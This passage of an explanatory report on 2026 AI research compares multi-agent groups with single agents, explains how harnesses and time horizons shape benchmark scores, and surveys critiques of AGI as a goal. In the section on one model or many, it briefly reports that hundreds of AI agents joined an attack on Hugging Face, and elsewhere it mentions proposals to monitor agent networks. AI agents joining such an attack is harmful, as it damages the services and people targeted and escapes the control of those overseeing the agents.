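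Averaged across all tasks and group designs, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents. The "best" column slightly overstates how well groups did, because it reports the best of four designs, chosen after the results were known. The software and command-line tests used only 20 problems each, so small differences on them mean little.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task's problems. If this is true in general, groups will lose their advantage on today's tasks as models improve, and will help mainly on tasks near the limit of what models can do. But the study covered only six kinds of task, and the single agent's success rate was above 45% on three of them, including crafting. With so few tasks, it is hard to tell whether extra agents don't help because the single agent is already good or because the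 work is hard to divide among them.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found little sign so far that groups of AI agents benefit, as human teams often do, from members who know different things. In 13 trials on the web task, they mixed stronger and weaker models or models from different companies. Mixed groups with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than groups made up only of the strong model. Mixed groups that debated as equals did 2 points better, and the researchers attribute most of that gain to the stronger member.

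### Equal computation

Five agents that confer for two rounds make about ten times as many calls to a model as one agent that answers once. If the group does better, the reason could be the conferring or the extra calls. Anthropic built a multi-agent research system in 2025. That year it argued, according to Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), that much of the apparent advantage of such systems comes from extra computation.

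A fair comparison is difficult even in careful studies. Kim, Gu and colleagues say in one passage that they matched the total number of steps, and in another that they matched the total number of *tokens*, the fragments of text that models read and write. They also report that groups took between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many turns as single agents. This makes the financial result less certain, but the crafting result still holds because the groups lost despite taking more turns.

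A simple way to use extra computation without a group is to ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) examined published results from nine studies and found 123 cases in which a group had beaten a single answer from one model and the study also reported a result for repeated answers. In 53 of these cases, the group did no better than the repeated answers.

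He also explains that if a single model answering repeatedly does as well as a group while using no more computation, conferring didn't help. If the group wins but used more computation, nobody can tell why it won, so the other 70 cases aren't necessarily successes for teamwork.

The clearest case comes from a study by Choi and colleagues, in which five agents answered a question and then debated it. The debate made the group less accurate. Over 14 combinations of model and test, a simple vote on the agents' five initial answers was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% after the debate and 67% for a single answer.

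Discussion can do this because agents persuade one another of wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose that in each round an agent with the wrong answer has a 30% chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of switching to the wrong one. If half the agents start out right, 15% of the group will switch to the right answer and 5% to the wrong one, so the share with the right answer will rise to 60% after one round. If 90% start out right, only 3% will switch to the right answer and 9% to the wrong one, so the share will fall to 84%. At these rates, discussion helps only groups in which fewer than 75% of agents start out right. This may partly explain why weaker agents gain more from working in groups.

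Voting has limits too. If five answers were independent and each had a 67% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 80% of the time. The vote in Choi and colleagues' study was less accurate than that, presumably in part because copies of a model tend to get the same questions wrong.

Groups ought to do best when their members have different information. Suppose three agents each see the result of one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. They can be certain of the answer if they combine all three results, but any two give no information about it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an open-weight model on a *hidden profile* task, which psychologists use to see whether a group can combine evidence split among its members. The debating agents did worse than random guessing among the four options. This was one model on one kind of task, and human groups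 often struggle with hidden profiles too, but the agents failed in the kind of situation where a group should have the most advantage.

### Why one agent should win, and when it doesn't

Tran and Kiela argue that a single agent should always be able to match a group. Suppose one agent reads a long file and sends a summary to a second agent, which answers a question about the file. A single agent with the file could write the same summary, then ignore the file and answer from the summary as the second agent would. It could therefore do at least as well as the pair, and might do better if the summary left something out.

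Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with groups of agents on questions that require several linked facts, using four models and five kinds of group. The single agent and each group had the same budget of *thinking tokens*, the text a model writes while working out its answer. With 100 tokens, too few for any useful reasoning, groups did better. With 500, the single agent averaged 39% and debate, the best kind of group, averaged 38%. Tran and Kiela report that at every budget above the lowest, the single agent was either the best or statistically tied with the best.

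Some individual results look less favourable to the single agent. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 500 tokens, debate scored 66% on one set of questions, compared with 60% for the single agent. But Tran and Kiela found that Gemini tended to stop well short of its thinking budget when called only once, and showed more thinking when several agents shared the same budget. The debating agents may therefore have done more thinking than the single agent, even though their official budgets were equal.

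*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated household tasks. A team with a planner, an executor and a critic succeeded at 73.9% of them, the same rate as a single agent, even when the team had two to three times as much computation.

The argument about the summary assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of all the text it is given. Real models don't, and they often become less accurate as their *context*, the text they have to take into account, gets longer. Tran and Kiela also tested deliberately damaged text, and when the damage was heavy, the result reversed and the group did better than the single agent.

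Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, combine the two problems in one model. A single agent makes more mistakes as its context grows, which they call the "attention tax". A group loses information whenever one agent summarises its work for the next, which they call the "handoff tax". Dividing the work is worthwhile when it reduces the attention tax by more than the handoff tax it adds.

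Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions, but each transaction adds to its context, so its failure rate rises to about 19% by the hundredth. Each handoff carries a 2% risk of failure. They chose numbers that seemed plausible rather than measuring them. The table uses these numbers to calculate the chance of finishing the ledger without a mistake.

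| Transactions | One agent throughout | New agent every 5 | New agent every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 94% | 88% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 5% |

Handing work from one agent to another only does harm when a task has five transactions. With twenty, occasional handoffs work best, but a handoff after every transaction is slightly worse than none. With a hundred, almost any division of the work is better than none. Two researchers could therefore run fair experiments and reach opposite conclusions because one chose short tasks and the other long ones.

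In a real test on a similar task, Anchan and Sen measured how a model's accuracy fell as the task got longer and how much accuracy it lost in a handoff. From these measurements, they predicted that groups with a new agent every five steps would start to outperform a single agent at 10 steps. The groups did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the prediction. The test covered only one task and one model. It included no runs shorter than 20 steps, so it didn't check whether the advantage begins at 10.

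The winner may not have been a group in any interesting sense. Each new agent was a copy of the same model, given only the task and its predecessor's notes. An engineer could get much the same effect by clearing one agent's context and letting it read its own notes, and Anchan and Sen discuss a system that does something like this. The copies win because each starts without the earlier context, not because they have any knowledge or point of view that a single model lacks. Whether to call them one agent with a notebook or twenty agents in a row is partly a matter of taste, much like where Otto's mind ends.

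Someone also has to decide how to divide the work. Anchan and Sen describe a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which repeated answers from one model beat six automatic systems for organising agents in almost every case, often at less than a tenth of the cost. On one task with a long context, those systems also failed, but a division of labour designed by a human expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. Much of the credit for that improvement belongs to the expert. Anchan and Sen also describe a study in which Meyerson and colleagues had agents complete a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error by giving each agent a single step and having several agents vote on it. People worked out how to divide that puzzle into steps long ago.

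### Debate inside a single model

A single agent that thinks for longer often matches a group, but its thinking may itself resemble a group discussion. *Reasoning models* write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and these chains can read like an argument, with interruptions such as "Wait" and "No, actually". *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this internal debate is a large part of why the models reason well. James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote it, also wrote the paper in which the Sumerian scribe appears.

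They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four conversational behaviours in the chains of thought: posing a question and answering it, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. Among chains of similar length, DeepSeek-R1's were 35 percentage points more likely than those of its ordinary counterpart to include questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to include a shift of perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points.

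Kim, Lai and colleagues tested whether the conversation affects accuracy by altering it in a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a technique that breaks the activity inside a model into thousands of *features*, each of which responds to something fairly specific. One feature responded to expressions of surprise or realisation in conversation, such as "Oh!". The model normally solved 27.1% of a set of 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. (One answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) It solved 54.8% when they amplified the feature and 23.8% when they suppressed it. Amplifying the feature also produced more of all four conversational behaviours, and the model checked its results more often.

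This is good evidence that the feature improves accuracy, but weaker evidence that conversation does. Kim, Lai and colleagues also amplified randomly chosen conversational features, which raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than random features unrelated to conversation. Most of the nearly 28-point gain therefore came from something specific to the feature they had picked. A marker of surprise may make a model stop and check its work, which people also do when they are alone.

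They also trained small models on the puzzles, rewarding right answers and the correct format but not conversation. Questions and conflicts still became more common in the models' chains of thought. In another experiment, they first showed some models examples solved as dialogues and others the same problems solved as monologues. After 40 steps of training, the dialogue version of one model was right about 38% of the time and the monologue version 28%. For a second model, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. But the first model eventually caught up with its dialogue version even without seeing any examples first, so the dialogues may mainly have helped it learn faster.

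Kim, Lai and colleagues then had Gemini count the different "voices" in each chain and describe their personalities. For a chemistry problem, it found five, including a sceptical checker. To test Gemini's reliability, they gave it transcripts of real debates with the names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers were close to the truth. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how many voices Gemini would find in an essay by one person who kept changing her mind.

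The paper takes no position on whether the chains of thought are a discussion in a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion. There is good reason to prefer the second description, because every voice in a chain can read everything the others have written, and none has its own evidence or can refuse to go along with the rest. Neither Sajjadi Mohammadabadi nor Kim, Gu and colleagues would count such a model as a group, because they count a single line of reasoning as one agent, however much self-reflection it includes.

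The debate within a single model may still be social in origin. The models learned from text in which people argue, and Vygotsky thought that children likewise learn to do alone what they first did with others. That supports the claim that groups *produce* intelligence. But if a single model can get much of the benefit of an argument on its own, then an isolated system can exercise intelligence, which counts against the claim that only groups can.

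### One model or many

METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the July attack on Hugging Face. AI agents can therefore already act together in far larger numbers than the nine or fewer that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested. We can't infer what much larger and longer-lived groups could do from experiments with a handful of agents and tasks that take minutes. People built their institutions over centuries, and AI agents haven't had comparable time to develop theirs.

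Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork hypothesis is that agents below the level of AGI may reach it by working together. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues describe large collectives as a route from AGI to something far beyond it. The experiments mainly concern the path to AGI, and their support for the patchwork hypothesis is mixed. Groups help when agents can work on separate parts of a task at the same time, or when the task is too long for one agent to keep track of. Otherwise, a single agent with the same computation usually does as well or better.

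If AGI is defined by capability and the number of parts is left open, these results don't count against it, because either a network or a single model could meet the definition. The financial analysis result is a problem only for the view that AGI must be one model working alone, and the crafting result only for the view that it can't be.

The task on which GPT-5 went from 57.0 to 96.5 offers stronger support for critics of AGI. The agents could do nearly all of the work once a person had decided how to divide it, but the automatic systems couldn't find a good division. Deciding who should do what in an unfamiliar situation is a large part of what makes a group generally capable. A network that depends on people for this isn't a patchwork AGI even by Tomašev and colleagues' weaker standard, which requires the agents to do the coordinating. Better systems could overcome this limit of the ones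 studied.

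## 2026: What should count as progress in AI

Experiments that compare one agent with several keep the model the same and change its surroundings. Anyone who tracks AI progress also has to decide how much of those surroundings to count. By late 2026 there were results for every unit of assessment from a single model to a whole organisation, and they differed so much that choosing the right unit could support almost any view of how fast AI was advancing.

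| Unit | What a tester scores | Usual comparison | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with minimal software | Answers or moves in a fixed test | Other models, or people who took the test alone | What the model could do with better memory or tools |
| Model with its maker's harness | The same test | Other models, often in different harnesses | How much of the result is due to the harness |
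| Group of agents | Tasks the group completes | One agent with equal computation | Which agent, or which division of labour, made the difference |
| Person using AI | Work finished in a day or a month | The same person, or a similar one, without AI | Whether anyone needed the extra work |
| Organisation | Products, discoveries or pace of improvement | The organisation's own past | Whether AI, money or new staff caused the change |

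The first row includes "minimal software" because nobody can test a model without a program to pass it the questions and collect its answers.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue.

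| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels. The harness changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 45 at high effort. Astra's score hardly changed with effort level in the Provider Adapter, but in the Standard harness it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

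OpenAI had already found the likely reason in July, when it investigated why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so poorly at these games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gains from higher scores, but it uses the same settings in its products, and ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later also showed a large effect.

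Both of Astra's scores are correct. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, so comparisons between models should use it. The Provider Adapter better shows what a customer could get from Astra. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage, like many other reports, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase over Sol.

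ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. This resembles Hendrycks and colleagues' suspicion of workarounds, but it is harder to defend here because the Provider Adapter preserves the model's own reasoning. A chess player who forgot her train of thought after every move would play badly, and nobody would call it cheating to restore her memory. But the Standard harness also tests whether a model knows what to write down, which is a real skill that Otto depends on whenever he uses his notebook.

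The human score is also ambiguous, because it could describe one person or a group. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the official game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public ones. Part of the difference arises because the scoring rewards players for using few moves. The rest is presumably because the 100% describes a group. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and a game counts as solvable by humans if some of them solved it. A reader who sees "humans 100%, Astra 62.7%" may well think that an ordinary person would outscore Astra.

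ARC Prize measured efficiency against the median number of moves among players who completed each level. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines. But ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

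### A skilled person's time

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a person would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the task length at which the model's success rate is 50%.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

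METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

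$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon and β = 1 would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May, was at least 16 hours, but METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. So 12 hours is the safer figure to quote. The higher values were unreliable because the set had too few long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

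Time horizon estimates also depend on the statistical methods used. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a mistake whose correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes a steady doubling time less meaningful than it looks on a chart.

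METR measures AI agents against people who are about as close to isolated minds as working professionals can be. Like new employees or freelance contractors, the people it times know little about the project and can't rely on years of conversations with colleagues. METR chose this arrangement to be fair to the agents, which lack that background too.

METR's measure can't be applied to work that needs an organisation, because it defines a task's length as the time one person takes to finish it. Building a container ship therefore has no length in this sense. Adding up the hours of everyone at the shipyard wouldn't help, since the total would be the time taken by an imaginary person with all their skills. METR also excludes work that is easy to divide, counting a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. That is sensible for measuring how long a model can keep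 track of a difficult problem, but it leaves out the ability to finish a thousand problems by a deadline, which organisations are good at.

### Benchmarks and real work

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on the tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

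In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that on real work, agents succeed 80% of the time only at tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

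But the gap depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their 50% horizon on real work was therefore probably around two hours. Naam quotes Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models, apparently at 50% success, which would make the gap 15 to 20 times. That is still a large gap, but it suggests that agents are both less capable and less predictable on real work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

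An agent's success rate at work also depends on which tasks people give it. Suppose an agent completes 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and eight in ten of its tasks are easy. Its overall success rate is 68%. A better model completes 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, so users trust it with more hard tasks, and only three in ten are now easy. The overall rate falls to 55%, even though the model is better at both kinds of task. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its staff may have changed what they delegate.

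A fixed set of real tasks avoids this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met the institute's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

Critics of AGI could take this as evidence that intelligence at work depends on what colleagues share. It probably does in part, since real tasks draw on earlier conversations and unwritten habits. But an able contractor also struggles in her first week, and nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. A tester could find out what the models lack by giving them the background that employees have and measuring how much of the gap remains.

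### More code, fewer extra releases

Software developers usually submit changes to a shared program as *pull requests*, which colleagues can review before accepting. At one firm that used AI, pull requests per developer reached 2.09 times their earlier level (He and colleagues, 2026). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%.

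A collectivist would expect this result, because groups make software and making each member faster does little for the group. But the figures also fit a more ordinary explanation. If coding originally took up about 36% of the time needed for a release, making it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30%, with everything else taking as long as before. The remaining time could be spent on meetings and reviews, but it could equally be spent by one person testing her own program and deciding what to build next.

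Comparing teams with solo developers would help separate the two explanations. If solo developers have the same gap between code and releases, colleagues can't be the cause. If the gap widens as more people must approve a change, that supports the collectivist reading.

Delay may also explain some of the gap. Code written in March may not reach customers until autumn, and firms need time to reorganise. Tomašev and colleagues mention that electricity and information technology lowered measured productivity at first, while businesses were paying to adapt, and raised it later. Pull request counts are also easy to inflate, because a developer can double the number by splitting each change in two. So these studies are good evidence that an individual's output is a poor guide to an organisation's, but weak evidence about where intelligence resides.

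### A company as the unit

In late 2026, METR tried to measure AI's effect on an entire company by spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. But Anthropic's models had been improving only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

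METR gave the figure of 12 little weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that it came from informal polls that staff answered with little effort, and that faster individuals don't necessarily make a company faster. In a survey at OpenAI, researchers said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If they would be indifferent at that point, 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, so agents make the team about 1.7 times as productive. The answers are still hypothetical, but the question is better because a trade-off forces people to think about the whole team.

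Even when a company's progress is well measured, its cause remains uncertain. METR estimated, with a lot of doubt, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the change to higher spending and other inputs. Training compute is only one of these inputs, so METR could be right about it and still overestimate AI's contribution.

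OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect. Its agents' work grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, but its models improved by 16.4 points a year on its version of Epoch's index, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for leading models. The work that agents did in October may show up only in later models.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anyone with a subscription can test a model, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that access like METR's is at the company's discretion.

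METR's measure of Anthropic's pace is also less collective than it seems, because the 1.9 comes from an index of benchmark scores. METR assessed the organisation by how quickly its individual models got better at tests.

### Results that other scientists accept

Science offers a different kind of test, because researchers have to convince other researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions that human authors had also worked on. The agents did all the engineering, but the human authors rejected both results.

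This shows why counting completed experiments would overstate progress in research. It doesn't show that judging research requires a community, since one competent reader might have rejected the papers too. There were only two cases, and the judges had their own answers to the same questions. A stronger test would mix the agents' papers with human ones and send them to reviewers who didn't know which was which.

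People at OpenAI describe a similar division of labour. Those who work on safety and on the later stages of training said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, though models helped carry them out. Some who work on the first stage of training had developed ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

Credit is harder to assign when the contributors disagree. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

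If the group is right, a score that credits the discovery to the model alone leaves out four years of human work. But the dispute doesn't settle how much Claude contributed, because a useful last step can follow years of other people's work. Researchers could test this by giving the model only what was publicly known, without the group's findings, and seeing how far it gets. Hassabis's proposal to test a model on physics from before general relativity relies on the same idea. Who deserves credit is a separate question, which scientists settle by their own conventions about priority, as they do when no AI is involved.

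### How to recognise a patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues propose signs that might show a network of agents has general capability. The main one is that groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member could solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks the best groups can do and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They would also track which agents communicate with each other, to spot any stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information and acts as an "intelligence core".

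To check the main sign, testers would have to give every task to each member individually, with the same tools and computation as the group. They couldn't test every possible group, because ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and twenty can form more than a million. So they would have to watch the groups that arise, which requires records from many competing companies. A dense cluster of messages could also be an ordinary system, such as one for billing.

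The main sign of collective ability, that a network can do tasks no member can do alone, can almost disappear even as the network becomes much more capable. Suppose a network can do 60 tasks out of 100, and some member working alone could do 40 of them. The other 20 show a collective ability. A year later the network can do 85, but its members have also improved, and 83 of those tasks are now within reach of some member working alone. Only 2 tasks still show a collective ability.

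A network could also be general without ever doing anything that no member could do alone. In the village with ten crafts, a single specialist does each job from start to finish. An AI network that always sent each task to the right specialist would be just as broad. To detect this kind of generality, testers should compare the range of tasks the whole network can handle with the range of its broadest member.

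Networks can also grow without any improvement in the models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends continue. At a fourfold rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, and a budget that pays for 1,000 agents this year would pay for 4,000 next year. Tests of the model would not detect this growth. Whether 4,000 agents achieve much more than 1,000 depends on the work, as the experiments on groups showed.

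### Why testers should still score single models

Despite the many gaps between models and results, testing models one at a time has practical advantages over studying wider units such as companies. A tester can repeat the tests. METR launches about 1,000 runs for each model, and the whole evaluation typically takes one or two weeks, including checks for cheating. By contrast, nobody can rerun Anthropic's last year without AI to see what would have happened.

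Single-model tests also give results early. A company can test a model before releasing it, when there is still time to add safeguards or cancel the release. The effects on an organisation appear only after people have used the model for months. By then the organisation may also have new staff and more computers, which would make the model's own effect harder to identify.

The main danger is that testers keep measuring what is easy to measure. A program can check whether code runs, but a person has to judge a research proposal, and the November results suggest that models are weaker on work that needs human judgment. Testers can reduce this problem by paying people to grade some of the work, though that makes the tests slower and less exact.

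They can also widen the unit one step at a time and report the result at each step. ARC Prize did this for Astra by keeping the model and games the same and changing the harness, so it could attribute the 36 points at maximum effort to how the harness handled memory. A firm could go further and give the same tasks to the model in its usual harness, to employees without AI and to employees with it. If the employees with AI did no better than the model, their colleagues' knowledge would be adding little to those tasks. If they did much better, the firm would know how much of its "AI progress" still depended on people.

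## 2026: What AI research and policy should aim at

Even a perfect measure of AI progress would not settle what researchers and governments should aim for. Some critics want the field to drop AGI as its guiding goal. Jordan wants engineers to design markets, and Evans and colleagues want them to design institutions. Some researchers at Google DeepMind want safeguards in place in case AGI arrives as a network of agents. Companies and policymakers still decide when to act based on the concept of AGI or on tests of individual models.

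### Dropping AGI as the guiding goal

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence is a *thick concept*, one that both describes something and evaluates it. Health is another, since a doctor who calls a patient healthy describes the patient's body and also implies that its condition is good. Similarly, anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having.

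Proposed tests of AGI and similar goals reflect very different decisions about which abilities matter. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested asking an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested sending a machine into an ordinary American home to make coffee. A machine could pass either test and fail the other, and no experiment could show which ability matters more.

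Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider such choices mistakes, but they object when companies present them as technical questions and settle them alone. They want the people affected to have a say. They also mention disability advocates who criticise standard intelligence tests for ignoring what a disabled person can do within a broader social context. This criticism resembles the individual-mind objection, but it concerns the conditions of the test. A deaf candidate who does well with an interpreter still has the ability the test is meant to measure.

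Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the longer case against AGI as a goal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals and think they agree | Journalists repeat claims about AGI without asking which definition applies |
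| Supercharging bad science | Vague goals lead to tests that don't measure what researchers claim | Researchers credit a model with "imagination" because it links objects to their context |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one | Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence |
| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck decides which goals people pursue | Researchers chase benchmark records because these bring money and prestige |
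| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions | Nobody can say what normal operating conditions are for a "universal" system |
| Normalised exclusion | A few companies and disciplines set goals for everyone | Image-recognition software still mislabelled Black people years after the problem became known |

The trap about bad science includes confusing exploring with confirming. Suppose a researcher tries 20 changes to a model, none of which helps, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one will. If she reports that one as though she had predicted it, readers will think it confirms a theory when it was luck. A goal as vague as AGI makes this easier, because she can describe almost any higher score as a step towards it.

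"Generality debt" is a play on *technical debt*, the programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. A hospital might buy a general assistant without deciding whether it will write letters or check drug doses. Someone still has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable in each job, preferably before patients depend on the assistant.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many of them at once, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. They also recommend spreading computing power more evenly across different approaches. One of their reasons is that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades while a rival approach was in fashion.

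Whether to spread resources across many projects depends on how much each project needs. Suppose one large project has a 50% chance of success, while five smaller ones, each with a fifth of the money, have a 20% chance each. If their chances are independent, at least one of the five will succeed 67% of the time. But if a project needs half the money to work at all, all five will fail. Training a leading language model is closer to the second case, since even top universities have a small fraction of the necessary computing power. Many medical or scientific tools are much cheaper to build, so spreading resources suits them better.

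One objection is that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that this might work to some extent and credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding some of the traps. But they argue that AGI appeals to people because it offers a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the word has attracted too much hype for a careful definition to rescue it.

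Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' advice to be specific is much stronger than their alternative to AGI. If the field must have a common goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings, which is at least as vague as AGI and at least as disputed. A company that sells AI companions and a psychologist who wants to ban them could both accept that goal. The paper would settle such disagreements through democratic deliberation, which is a sensible way to choose goals but doesn't give an engineer anything to build.

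The philosopher Jonathan Rowson thinks, in *AGI: The tragic irony and the wrong priority* (2026), that AGI would be the wrong priority even if everyone agreed on its meaning. He finds it ironic that our safety depends on teaching AI to choose the right goals when we have chosen the wrong goal for AI. He doubts that many of the world's major problems come from a lack of general intelligence. He blames greed, delusion, warmongering and perverse incentives, and expects greater intelligence to amplify such faults.

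Rowson allows that medicine may be an exception, but it is a very large one, because disease kills far more people than war does. He also moves too quickly from the cause of a problem to its solution, since better technology can help with problems that bad motives caused. Greed may keep a coal-fired power station open, but if engineers make solar power cheap enough, a greedy owner will switch. Better technology can also give a belligerent government better weapons, though, so Rowson's worry about amplification remains.

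He describes AGI as both philosophically incoherent and extremely risky. These claims are compatible because people can do harm while pursuing a confused aim, as alchemists did when they poisoned themselves with mercury trying to make gold.

### Jordan's market for data

Jordan, who thinks much of human intelligence is social in origin, wants a branch of engineering that treats social welfare as a design requirement from the start. One of his examples is a three-layer market made up of users, a platform and companies that buy data.

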